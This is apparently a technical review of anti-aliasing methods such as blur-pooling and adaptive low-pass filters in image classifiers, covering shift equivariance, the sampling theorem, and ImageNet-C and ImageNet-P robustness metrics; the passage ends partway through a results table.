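# Anti-aliased downsampling and biologically inspired front ends for robustness to image perturbations

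## Shift invariance, image corruptions and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They do well on photographs that resemble the training set but much worse on pictures with added noise, blur or fog. Sometimes even a one-pixel shift, which no viewer would notice, changes the label. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, made a one-pixel change to each of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. The top label changed in up to about 30% of cases, depending on the network and on how they made the change.

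Engineers can address the problem through the training data or through the architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers. Researchers have done sustained work on two architectural remedies. The first, blur-pooling, inserts a small smoothing filter where the network discards pixels. The second replaces the network's first layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. Whether either remedy works depends a good deal on how robustness is measured, and the literature uses at least half a dozen similar-sounding measures.

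### Convolution, stride and pooling

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number under it and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, the feature map. Training sets the weights, which are the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere. A layer normally has many kernels, each producing its own feature map, or channel. The layer is followed by a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

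The kernel need not stop at every position. With a stride of 2 it moves two positions at a time, and the feature map comes out half as wide and half as high. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that this amounts to moving one position at a time and keeping one output in two, so stride is a form of subsampling. For an input i positions wide, a kernel k wide, p zeros of padding at each edge and a stride of s, the output width is

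o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. An image 224 pixels wide, under a kernel 7 wide with padding 3 and stride 2, gives a map 112 wide.

Max-pooling also slides a window across the map, usually with a stride, but it has no weights and outputs the largest value in the window. It makes a network only partly invariant to small translations, although Dumoulin and Visin repeat the common view that the invariance is complete. The maximum is the same wherever in the window the largest value sits, but a one-pixel shift can push that value into the next window.

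*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, the network used in most experiments on the two remedies. It was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and tested on the 50,000 validation images. A 7 × 7 convolution with stride 2 reduces the 224 × 224 image to 112 × 112, and a max-pooling layer reduces that to 56 × 56. Sixteen blocks follow in four groups, and each of the last three groups halves the width and height again, to 28, 14 and 7. Each block has three convolutions and a shortcut that adds the block's input x to their output F(x), so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. Global average pooling then reduces each 7 × 7 channel to its mean before the final layer. The first convolution, the 48 convolutions in the blocks and the final layer make up the network's 50 layers.

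### Equivariance, invariance and what stride does to them

Write Shift(X) for the image X moved by some number of pixels, and F for a layer or a stack of layers. F is shift-equivariant if, for every shift,

F(Shift(X)) = Shift(F(X)).

Moving the picture then moves the feature map by the same amount and changes nothing else. A function G is shift-invariant if, for every shift,

G(Shift(X)) = G(X).

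A classifier should be shift-invariant, since a cat moved two pixels to the left is still a cat, but its inner layers should be equivariant, since the position of an ear relative to an eye carries information. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) shows how the two properties combine. If F is equivariant and G is invariant, then G(F(Shift(X))) = G(Shift(F(X))) = G(F(X)). Convolution with stride 1 is equivariant, and global average pooling is invariant because a mean does not depend on where the values are. A network with only these parts would be shift-invariant, except for effects at the image edges.

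The argument fails when a layer has a stride greater than 1. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a detector that responds only when a particular part of an object is exactly at the centre of its kernel. With stride 2, the layer keeps that response when the part falls on an even pixel and discards it when the part falls on an odd one. A one-pixel shift can therefore remove the response entirely and change the mean. This is a case of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as a false coarse pattern.

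A convolutional network that subsamples is guaranteed to be shift-equivariant only for shifts by a whole multiple of its total subsampling factor. For ResNet-50 the factor is 224/7 = 32, so the guarantee covers one in 32 × 32 = 1,024 two-dimensional shifts. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) calls this weaker property periodic shift equivariance and measures it inside VGG, an older convolutional network, where the period doubles at each subsampling layer.

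Equivariance must be defined carefully when the image and the feature map have grids of different sizes. A two-pixel shift of the image should move a stride-2 map by one position, but a one-pixel shift should move it by half a position, which the grid cannot represent directly. Zhang enlarges the maps to the size of the image before comparing them. Michaeli and colleagues treat the map as samples of a continuous signal and define fractional shifts on that signal.

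### Patches in a vision transformer

Vision transformers omit most of this machinery. The network in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. A 224 × 224 image with P = 16 gives 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a vector of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. Each self-attention layer then updates every patch vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. An extra vector, the class token, gathers the information that the final layer uses to predict the label.

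The first step of a vision transformer has a large stride. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, note that cutting the picture into patches and embedding them is the same operation as a convolution with kernel width P and stride P, where P is the patch width. When the picture moves by one pixel, every patch holds different pixels. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, examined each part of the architecture. Global self-attention, normalization and the small networks that process each patch vector preserve equivariance, meaning that shifting the patch vectors shifts their output. The patch step and the position embeddings break it, as does attention that works within local windows to reduce computation.

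### ImageNet-C and corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the two benchmarks on which much of the evidence rests. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation images under 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
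- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions and provides four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning.

Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that model f mislabels under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares that with AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012:

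CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually printed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Suppose a model mislabels 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of images at the five severities of Gaussian noise, which sum to 350. AlexNet averages 88.6% here, a sum of 443, so the model's corruption error for Gaussian noise is 350/443, or 79%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 80 on Gaussian noise and 57 on brightness, and has an mCE of 76.7.

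Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are much harder than others. The division also changes what each point of error is worth. Ten points less error on Gaussian noise lower that corruption's score by 11; ten points less on brightness, where AlexNet errs only 56.5% of the time, lower it by 18. Here are two invented models on just these two corruptions:

| Model | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, brightness | Mean raw error | Mean corruption error |
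|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 100 |
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 69.3 |
| B | 71% | 31% | 51% | 67.5 |

B makes more mistakes than A but has the better mCE. Other papers report corruption accuracy, which is 100% minus the mean raw error, so higher is better. For the same ResNet-50, Zhang reports a mean raw error of 60.6%, which is a corruption accuracy of 39.4%, and an mCE of 76.4. Comparing the 60.6 from one paper with the 76.4 from another would therefore suggest an improvement of about 16 points when the network is the same.

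A model that makes fewer mistakes on all images, clean or corrupted, will have a lower mCE even if corruption hurts it as much as before. To account for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its relative mCE is 105.0. It therefore loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does, and its better mCE comes from its lower clean error. ResNeXt-101, a later and larger relative of ResNet, loses less to corruption than AlexNet, with an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1 in the same tests.

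### ImageNet-P and flip rate

ImageNet-P measures how often the label changes between nearly identical pictures. It turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, under ten perturbations: Gaussian and shot noise, motion and zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In a translation sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The flip probability FP(f, p) is the share of comparisons between successive frames in which model f changes its top label under perturbation p. Noise frames have no natural order, so there the comparison is with the clean first frame. The flip rate again divides by AlexNet's figure,

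FR(f, p) = FP(f, p) / FP(AlexNet, p),

and the mean flip rate, mFR, averages it over the ten perturbations.

Two 31-frame translation sequences contain 60 comparisons between consecutive frames. If a model changes its label in 3 of them, its flip probability is 5%. Dividing that by AlexNet's flip probability of 11.01% gives a flip rate of 45%. As before, the raw and normalized figures are easy to confuse, and here they differ even more. Zhang's ResNet-50 flips in 7.92% of comparisons on average, but its mean flip rate (mFR) is 58.0.

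### Accuracy, stability and resistance to attack

Researchers use "robustness" for at least three properties. Let f(x) be the label a model gives to image x, and let y be the correct label.

- Accuracy on corrupted images is how often f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c.
- Stability is how often f(ε(x)) = f(x), averaged over small changes ε.
- Resistance to attack is how often f(x + δ) = y for every δ below some size limit.

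A stability score is worth little without an accuracy score, because stability is defined without reference to the correct label. A classifier that labels every image "toucan" has an mFR of 0, and shifting an image never changes its prediction. However, it is right on only one image in a thousand. Its error on every ImageNet-C corruption is 99.9%, giving an mCE of about 129, far worse than AlexNet.

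Real networks show a milder split between corruption robustness and stability. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tables, ResNet-18 is more robust to corruption than VGG-19 (mCE 84.7 against 88.9) but less stable (mFR 72.8 against 66.9). Two architectures that process an image at several scales at once lowered mCE to about 73 without noticeably improving stability.

Resistance to attack differs from both because it concerns the worst case. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights, computes the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel, and nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the error. The resulting pattern is specific to that network and often invisible. Random noise of the same size almost never produces it, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that networks can withstand random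 noise and remain vulnerable to attack. A defence that fails against attacks can also make a network more stable under other perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already broken, cut label flips by 41% on a small-image version of ImageNet-P. None of the three properties can safely be inferred from another.

### Measuring sensitivity to shifts

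Shifting an image leaves a gap that must be filled. In a circular shift, the pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite one. No information is lost, which makes circular shifts convenient for theory, but the result usually has a seam that no camera would produce. The seam disappears when the background is uniform, as in a retinal scan. A crop shift imitates a small turn of the camera. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) moves a 224 × 224 window within a 256 × 256 image and gives the network only the pixels inside the window. Moving the window one pixel sideways removes a column of pixels at one edge and adds a new column of the scene at the other. No architecture can guarantee invariance to crop shifts, because the object may leave the frame.

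Shift consistency is the share of cases in which two random shifts of one image get the same label. Some papers, including Shifman and Weiss, instead compare the original with one random shift. Worst-case shift robustness is the share of images whose label no allowed shift can change. It cannot exceed consistency over the same shifts, because an image is excluded if even one shift changes its label. For ResNet-50 and crop shifts of one pixel, Shifman and Weiss measured a consistency of 94.5% and a worst-case robustness of 86.5%. With shifts of nine pixels, consistency fell only to 91.6%, while worst-case robustness fell to 69.8%.

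Many papers call the worst-case figure "adversarial robustness", although a bad shift can be found by trial and error, without gradients. Some also require the label to be correct at every shift, so a model gets no credit for consistently giving the same wrong label. Using this stricter measure, Michaeli and Soudry found in 2025 that XCiT-Small, a transformer with 82.0% ordinary accuracy, scored only 70.9% when an adversary could choose the circular shift.

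The test protocol matters about as much as the choice of measure. Azulay and Weiss tested one ResNet-50 with one-pixel shifts made in two ways. The predicted label changed in 6% of cases when they moved a crop window, and in 20% when they shrank the picture, placed it on a black canvas and moved it there.

### Why a fixed remedy appeals

Training a classifier on altered images can make it more robust, but unlike a fixed filter, this method needs examples of the corruption, and its benefits may not extend beyond them. Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained on randomly shifted crops learn invariance only for images very similar to the training images, whereas the stride-1 argument above applies to any image. Earlier work reviewed by Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

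Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, inserted low-pass filters, which remove fine detail, without adding trainable parameters. They argue that changing the training data alone cannot have the same effect in a ResNet, because some of its subsampling layers have kernels one pixel wide, which cannot smooth their input.

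Fixed processing can also reduce robustness. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a standard denoising filter in front of a ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images without noise.

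## How subsampling causes aliasing and how blur-pooling reduces it

A layer with stride 2 keeps only one position in four of a feature map, which can cause aliasing. Engineers have long reduced this problem in images and sound recordings by smoothing the signal before discarding samples. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows that keeping only every k-th pixel of a photograph of a brick wall turns the bricks into speckle, but blurring the photograph first keeps the wall recognizable. Blur-pooling likewise blurs feature maps inside a network before subsampling them.

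### The sampling theorem

A row of pixels is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, measured in cycles per pixel. A wave that repeats every ten pixels has a frequency of 0.1. By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if all its frequencies lie below half the sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. On the full pixel grid, the limit is 0.5 cycles per pixel, the frequency of a pattern that switches between light and dark at every pixel. A stride of 2 halves the sampling rate, so the limit drops to 0.25, or one cycle every four pixels.

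Take a wave above the new limit, cos(2π · 0.4n), which repeats every 2.5 pixels. Keeping only the even positions, n = 2m, gives

cos(2π · 0.4 · 2m) = cos(2π · 0.8m) = cos(2π · 0.2m) = cos(2π · 0.1 · 2m).

The middle step works because 0.8m and −0.2m differ by a whole number of turns, and an angle and its negative have the same cosine. The surviving samples repeat the sequence 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31. A wave that repeats every ten pixels produces exactly the same samples, so the two waves cannot be told apart after subsampling. In general, a stride of 2 makes a frequency f between 0.25 and 0.5 look like 0.5 − f.

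If the fine wave moves one pixel to the right, its samples at the even positions match the ten-pixel wave moved four pixels to the right. A genuine ten-pixel wave would have moved only one pixel. Aliasing causes sensitivity to shifts because the false waves move by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the wrong direction, as when a car's wheels seem to spin backwards on film. The genuine waves move correctly, so the sum of the two changes shape.

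Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, state that subsampling a two-dimensional map with stride s makes each frequency component of the new map the mean of s² components of the old one. With stride 2, each new component averages one component that belongs at that frequency with three aliases. The new map alone isn't enough to separate their contributions, so a low-pass filter has to remove the aliases before subsampling.

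### Why equivariance survives only at multiples of the stride

Equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of the total stride, because subsampling with stride s keeps only positions 0, s, 2s and so on. If the input shifts by s positions, the layer keeps the same values and its output shifts by one position. If the input shifts by less than s, the layer keeps values that it previously discarded.

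Strides multiply through a network, so two stride-2 layers together preserve only shifts that are multiples of four pixels. A two-pixel shift of the image becomes a one-position shift after the first layer, which the second layer does not preserve, while a four-pixel shift becomes two positions and then one. Azulay and Weiss trace this observation to a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues. They put the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, nearly twice that of ResNet-50. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), the accuracy of networks based on VGG peaked at shifts that were multiples of the pooling stride and dipped in between.

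The sampling theorem implies that if a map contains only frequencies below the Nyquist limit of the subsampled grid, the even positions and the odd positions each fully determine the same smooth curve. Shifting the input by one pixel then shifts the layer's output by half a position. The output values change, but they still describe the same curve. A filter that removes the higher frequencies can in this sense restore equivariance for shifts that are not multiples of the stride.

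### The max-pooling example

Zhang demonstrates aliasing and blur-pooling on a row of eight numbers. Max-pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 is the same as taking the maximum at every position (dense max) and then keeping every second result. Shifting the input by one step has the same effect as keeping the odd results instead of the even ones. The blur filter is [1, 2, 1], divided by 4 so that its weights sum to one, and the row wraps around at its ends.

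| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Dense max | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Even positions (ordinary max-pooling) | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Odd positions (after a one-step shift) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Dense max, then blur | .5, .75, 1, .75, .5, .75, 1, .75 |
| Even positions | .5, 1, .5, 1 |
| Odd positions (after a one-step shift) | .75, .75, .75, .75 |

Without the blur, shifting the input by one step changes the output from an alternating pattern to a constant and doubles its mean from 0.5 to 1. With the blur, the outputs for the original and shifted inputs differ by at most 0.25 at any position, and both have a mean of 0.75.

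Splitting the dense max into waves shows where the improvement comes from and why it is incomplete. The row is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave of amplitude 0.5 that repeats every four positions, and a wave of amplitude 0.25 that repeats every two. The two-position wave is far above the new limit. Subsampling turns it into a constant, −0.25 on the even positions and +0.25 on the odd ones, which causes the jump in the mean. The [1, 2, 1] filter removes this wave completely. The four-position wave is exactly at the limit, where the samples are ambiguous. The even positions fall on its peaks and troughs, while the odd positions fall on its zeros. The filter only halves this wave, so the outputs still differ, with [.5, 1, .5, 1] from the even positions and [.75, .75, .75, .75] from the odd ones.

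### Blur-pooling for each kind of layer

Early convolutional networks used average pooling, which smooths as it subsamples. Max-pooling displaced it because it gave better accuracy, and researchers came to treat the two as rivals. By splitting max-pooling into two steps, Zhang can have both. Reading each line from right to left, with m for the width of the blur, k for the width of the window or kernel and s for the stride:

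MaxPool(k, s) = Subsample(s) ∘ Max(k)

becomes

Subsample(s) ∘ Blur(m) ∘ Max(k) = BlurPool(m, s) ∘ Max(k).

A strided convolution followed by a ReLU becomes a convolution with stride 1, a ReLU and then the blur-pool:

ReLU ∘ Conv(k, s) → BlurPool(m, s) ∘ ReLU ∘ Conv(k, 1).

Average pooling is already a blur-pool with equal weights, so a better filter simply takes its place:

AvgPool(k, s) → BlurPool(m, s).

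Blur-pooling adds no trainable weights, but it does add computation, because the maximum or the convolution also runs at positions that the layer then discards. In a small VGG network on 32 × 32 images, the dense maximum made a forward pass 3.0% slower, and a filter three weights wide added another 5.5%. Averaging the network's output over every shift would take 1,024 times as much computation. Running a convolution densely adds more computation, since a stride of 1 produces four times as many outputs as a stride of 2. Zhang therefore leaves the first convolution of ResNet-50 unchanged, so the first halving of the image is unfiltered.

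He also tested two changes to the recipe on the same small network. Blurring before the maximum instead of after it lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6% and slightly lowered shift consistency. Letting training adjust the blur weights, starting from [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], did not lower accuracy, but shift consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, not stability, so the adjustable filter drifts away from smoothing.

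### Choosing a filter, and the cost in lost detail

Zhang compares three main filters: [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], each divided by the sum of its weights. The first averages two neighbours, and applying it twice gives the second and four times the third. For two dimensions, he takes the outer product of the filter with itself, so that [1, 2, 1] becomes a 3 × 3 grid with 4/16 at the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 at the corners.

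A filter of this family with k weights multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency f by cos(πf) raised to the power k − 1. For stride 2 this gives:

| Wave repeats every | [1, 1] | [1, 2, 1] | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 5 pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 4 pixels (new Nyquist frequency) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 pixels | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

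The 2.5-pixel wave from the earlier example loses 69% of its amplitude under the shortest filter and 99% under the longest. But the longest filter also removes more than half of the five-pixel wave, whose frequency is below the limit and which subsampling would have preserved. An ideal filter would pass every frequency below the limit and none above it, but its weights would have to extend across the whole map. A network can get the same result by converting the map to frequencies and deleting the high ones. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) does this in one of its two designs and uses blur-pooling in the other. *Studying inductive biases in image classification task* (2022) points out that many embedded devices lack the hardware for such conversions, which leaves short filters as the practical choice.

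When a row is dark except for one bright position, plain subsampling either keeps that position at full strength or loses it, depending on where it falls. Applying the [1, 2, 1] filter first always preserves some of the signal, but weakens it to either one value of 0.5 or two neighbouring values of 0.25.

Blurring improved accuracy in Zhang's ImageNet experiments despite the lost detail. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.16% to 76.81% with the [1, 1] filter, 76.83% with [1, 2, 1] and 77.04% with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. All three filters also helped the other architectures he tried, though AlexNet gained 0.69 points from the shortest filter and only 0.03 from the longest. Zhang interprets the gains as regularization, meaning that the filter discourages the network from relying on accidental detail in the training images.

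Wide filters improve accuracy less reliably than narrow ones. For ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, he reports 77.37% accuracy without filters and 77.92% with the five-weight filter. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, trained the same architecture and got 77.7% both without a filter and with a fixed 5 × 5 filter, but 78.4% with a fixed 3 × 3 filter. For a VGG network trained on shifted images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, accuracy fell from 93.8% without filters to 93.2% with a seven-weight filter.

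The loss is clearest when a network has to produce detail. Zhang also added blur filters to a network that generates images of building façades from labelled maps. The [1, 2, 1] filter largely preserved image quality, but wider filters made the images too smooth and noticeably reduced their quality.

### Where the filters belong

Blur-pooling applies a fixed low-pass filter at almost every strided layer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many of these layers can learn their own low-pass filter, in which case the fixed one removes detail for no benefit. To decide where a filter is needed, they trace back from each subsampling step to the nearest nonlinear layer or shortcut addition before it. Both can introduce high frequencies, and only the operations between that point and the subsampling step are certain to have a chance of removing them. They call this stretch the aliasing critical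 path.

A convolution with a kernel one position wide cannot smooth its input, because it multiplies every frequency by the same number. The 7 × 7 convolution at the start of ResNet-50 is wide enough to learn a good low-pass filter, and the 3 × 3 convolutions inside the blocks can learn a rough one. But in the three blocks that halve the feature map's resolution, the shortcut uses a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2 to match the new size, so it cannot smooth the map before subsampling it.

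The papers also disagree on the order of operations. Zhang blurs after the ReLU, so the blur also smooths away the sharp transitions that the ReLU produces. Vasconcelos and colleagues blur between the convolution and the subsampling and apply the ReLU afterwards, so those transitions remain until the next strided layer.

They tested the argument by filtering one part of ResNet-50 at a time and training each version three times on ImageNet. The unfiltered network scored 76.49%. These are the accuracies with the fixed filter placed after the convolution or pooling step:

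| Part filtered | Filter 3 wide | 5 wide | 7 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided 1 × 1 shortcuts | 77.15% | 77.12% | 76.83% |
| Strided convolutions inside blocks | 76.88% | 76.83% | 76.74% |
| Max-pooling layer | 76.56% | 76.43% | 76.35% |
| First 7 × 7 convolution | 76.10% | 75.72% | 75.47% |
| Every convolutional layer | 73.91% | 70.71% | 68.00% |

Filtering the shortcuts alone raised accuracy by 0.66 points. Filtering the shortcuts, the strided block convolutions and the max-pooling together gave the best accuracy, 77.47%. Placing filters of width seven on both sides of every convolution lowered accuracy to 61.52%. In a direct comparison against a baseline of 76.7%, the authors measured 77.2% for Zhang's design and 77.5% for their own, which uses fewer and smaller filters. Their design also made fewer errors on corrupted images.

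The collapse in the last row of the table shows that smoothing is harmful where there is no aliasing to prevent. It is not evidence against Zhang, who filters only layers that subsample. The loss at the first convolution fits the claim that this layer learns its own filter, but it also fits the simpler explanation that blurring at the start destroys image detail that no later layer can recover.

The max-pooling result fits the argument poorly. A max-pooling layer has no weights, so it cannot learn to smooth, yet adding a filter there raised accuracy by only 0.07 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. The overall benefit also shrank with longer training. After 180 passes through the data instead of 90, the unfiltered network reached 77.36% and the filtered one 77.76%.

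Results from another architecture, EfficientNet-B0, weakly support the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues. EfficientNet-B0 has no strided 1 × 1 shortcuts, and its strided layers have kernels at least three wide, so they expected it to gain less from filters. It did, with accuracy rising from 76.40% to 76.65%.

*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had already changed the shortcuts for a different reason. A strided 1 × 1 convolution ignores three quarters of its input, so the paper puts a 2 × 2 average pooling in front of it to make every position contribute. This is blur-pooling with the [1, 1] filter. The change raised accuracy from 76.87% to 77.16% in a ResNet-50 that already had two other small changes. *ResNeSt* (2020) adopted the same shortcut and also replaced the strided convolutions inside the blocks with average pooling, to preserve spatial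 information for tasks such as object detection.

This second rationale makes the ablation harder to interpret, because a filter on the shortcut both reduces aliasing and lets the network use values it would otherwise have discarded. Vasconcelos and colleagues included a control for the wider view that a filter gives a layer, in which the subsampling happens before the trainable convolution. At the max-pooling layer this control scored 74.88%, below the unfiltered network, so a wider view does not help by itself. But they could not run the control on the shortcuts, where the gain was largest, because it needs a kernel wider than one position. It remains open whether the gain comes from less aliasing or from less discarded data, but the placement advice holds under either explanation.

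*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) provides a clean test of the idea that filters matter most where a network cannot compensate. Its PFNet18 is a ResNet-18 in which every kernel wider than one position is a fixed edge detector, and training adjusts only the 1 × 1 convolutions that combine their outputs. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, smoothing the input to the three strided shortcuts raised PFNet18's accuracy from 72.4% to 80.7%. The same change raised an ordinary ResNet-18 from 73.4% to 74.4%, which the paper does not count as significant. In a layer with many trainable kernels, other kernels can pass on what one misses, whereas PFNet18 applies a single fixed kernel to each channel and depends on its shortcuts for the rest.

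A network that can learn a low-pass filter will not necessarily learn one. Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, suggest that training may not favour one, because images of the same size and format produce the same aliasing in training and in testing. A network can come to rely on those artefacts and then fail on images of another size or compression format. Experiments with trainable filters have given mixed results. *Studying inductive biases in image classification task* placed trainable 5 × 5 filters before the subsampling in a ResNet-50, and those in the first strided block learned to remove high frequencies while also detecting features. Zhang's trainable blur, however, started as a good low-pass filter and became a worse one during training.

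### Filters that adapt to the image

A fixed filter treats a noisy background and a clean outline in the same way. If it is strong enough for the noise, it blurs the outline too. Zou and colleagues therefore have the network choose a filter for each place. Before each subsampling step, a small convolutional block looks at the feature map and outputs nine weights for every position, enough for a 3 × 3 filter. It does so separately for eight groups of channels, because some channels carry edges and others smooth patches of colour. The filtered value at position (i, j) of channel c, in group g, is

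Y(i, j, c) = Σ w(i, j, g, p, q) · X(i + p, j + q, c),

summed over the nine offsets (p, q). A softmax function makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to one, so each filter is a weighted average and cannot sharpen. It need not smooth either. A weight of nearly one at the centre leaves the value almost untouched, and the filters behaved differently in different parts of a picture. They were close to uniform averages on detailed areas such as trees behind an elephant, and much more concentrated on smooth backgrounds.

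On ImageNet, ResNet-101's accuracy was 77.7% without filters, 78.4% with a fixed 3 × 3 filter and 79.0% with the adaptive one. Shift consistency rose from 90.6% to 91.6% with the fixed filter and 91.8% with the adaptive one, so most of the gain in stability came from fixed filtering, and the adaptive version mainly improved accuracy. The filters also helped with labelling every pixel in PASCAL VOC photographs, a task that depends on precise outlines. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 78.5% without filters to 79.4% with the fixed filter and 80.3% with the adaptive one.

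In tests on a smaller network, ResNet-18 with 112 × 112 images, most of the gain over a fixed filter came from varying the blur within each image. The plain network scored 66.5%, and adding either a fixed Gaussian filter or a single filter chosen for each image raised this to 66.7%. Choosing a filter for each position brought it to 67.7%, and also using separate filters for the channel groups brought it to 68.0%.

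The adaptive filter is more complex than blur-pooling. It adds 2.9% to 7.8% more parameters to a ResNet, and it raised ResNet-101's time per image from 4.3 to 6.4 milliseconds. Zou and colleagues found that widening the base network by about 6% gained only 0.1 points, so extra parameters alone do not explain the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues still object that the filter adds trainable and nonlinear parts, so its gains cannot be credited to reduced aliasing alone.

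### How ordinary networks cope with aliasing

Networks without any of these filters classify images well, so they must either avoid aliasing or tolerate it. To find out which, Ribeiro and Schön compared the feature maps of a trained ResNet-34 immediately before and after each of its seven subsampling steps. They counted a frequency component as present if it exceeded a tenth of the largest one. Averaged over the ImageNet test images, about half of the components after subsampling contained aliases. In most of these, several of the original frequencies had merged into one, which is the hardest case to undo. The network had not learned to prevent this, although it had plenty of trainable kernels that could have done so.

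Aliasing was more common in the deeper layers. In the early layers, more of the components were too weak to count. This may be why Vasconcelos and colleagues gained so little from a filter at the max-pooling layer.

A network can learn to distinguish frequencies despite aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön generated 32 × 32 images of wave patterns with 400 different frequencies and trained networks to identify the frequency. To do this, a network must keep the frequencies distinct when it subsamples. A 20-layer ResNet reached 99.2% accuracy, even though more than half of its frequency components were aliased after subsampling. On noisier images, adding channels improved the results, but adding layers did not.

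One proposed explanation for how networks can separate aliased frequencies is redundancy between channels. Suppose that subsampling merges a coarse wave of strength a with a fine wave of strength b. One channel might record a + b, and another, with a different kernel, a − b. Neither channel is enough by itself, but a later layer can recover a from their sum and b from their difference. This is consistent with the sampling theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for recovery (that the frequencies are low enough) but not a necessary one.

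Ribeiro and Schön also found almost the same share of aliased components in images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and in those it got wrong, so the amount of aliasing does not predict mistakes on ordinary test images. Aliasing could still cause sensitivity to shifts, which they did not test. A network can learn to classify an object correctly from aliased feature maps and still give a different answer when the sampling grid moves by one pixel.

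If networks can work around aliasing, removing it should make little difference to clean accuracy. Anti-aliasing filters do improve it, but usually by less than a percentage point for ResNet-50 and larger networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* suggests that coping with aliasing uses up resources. That would fit both findings, because channels that duplicate one another to undo the aliasing are not available for anything else. None of these studies directly measured how many resources this takes.

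## Effects of blur-pooling on corruption error and prediction stability

Blur-pooling raises ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs by less than one percentage point, but it has a larger effect on stability. In 2019 Zhang tested the same filtered networks on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P:

| Network | mCE | mFR | Raw corruption error | Raw flip rate | Shift consistency | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
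| ResNet-50, no filter | 76.4 | 58.0 | 60.6% | 7.92% | 89.20% | 76.16% |
| with [1, 1] | 75.2 | 56.3 | 59.5% | 7.71% | 89.96% | 76.81% |
| with [1, 2, 1] | 73.7 | 51.9 | 58.4% | 7.05% | 90.91% | 76.83% |
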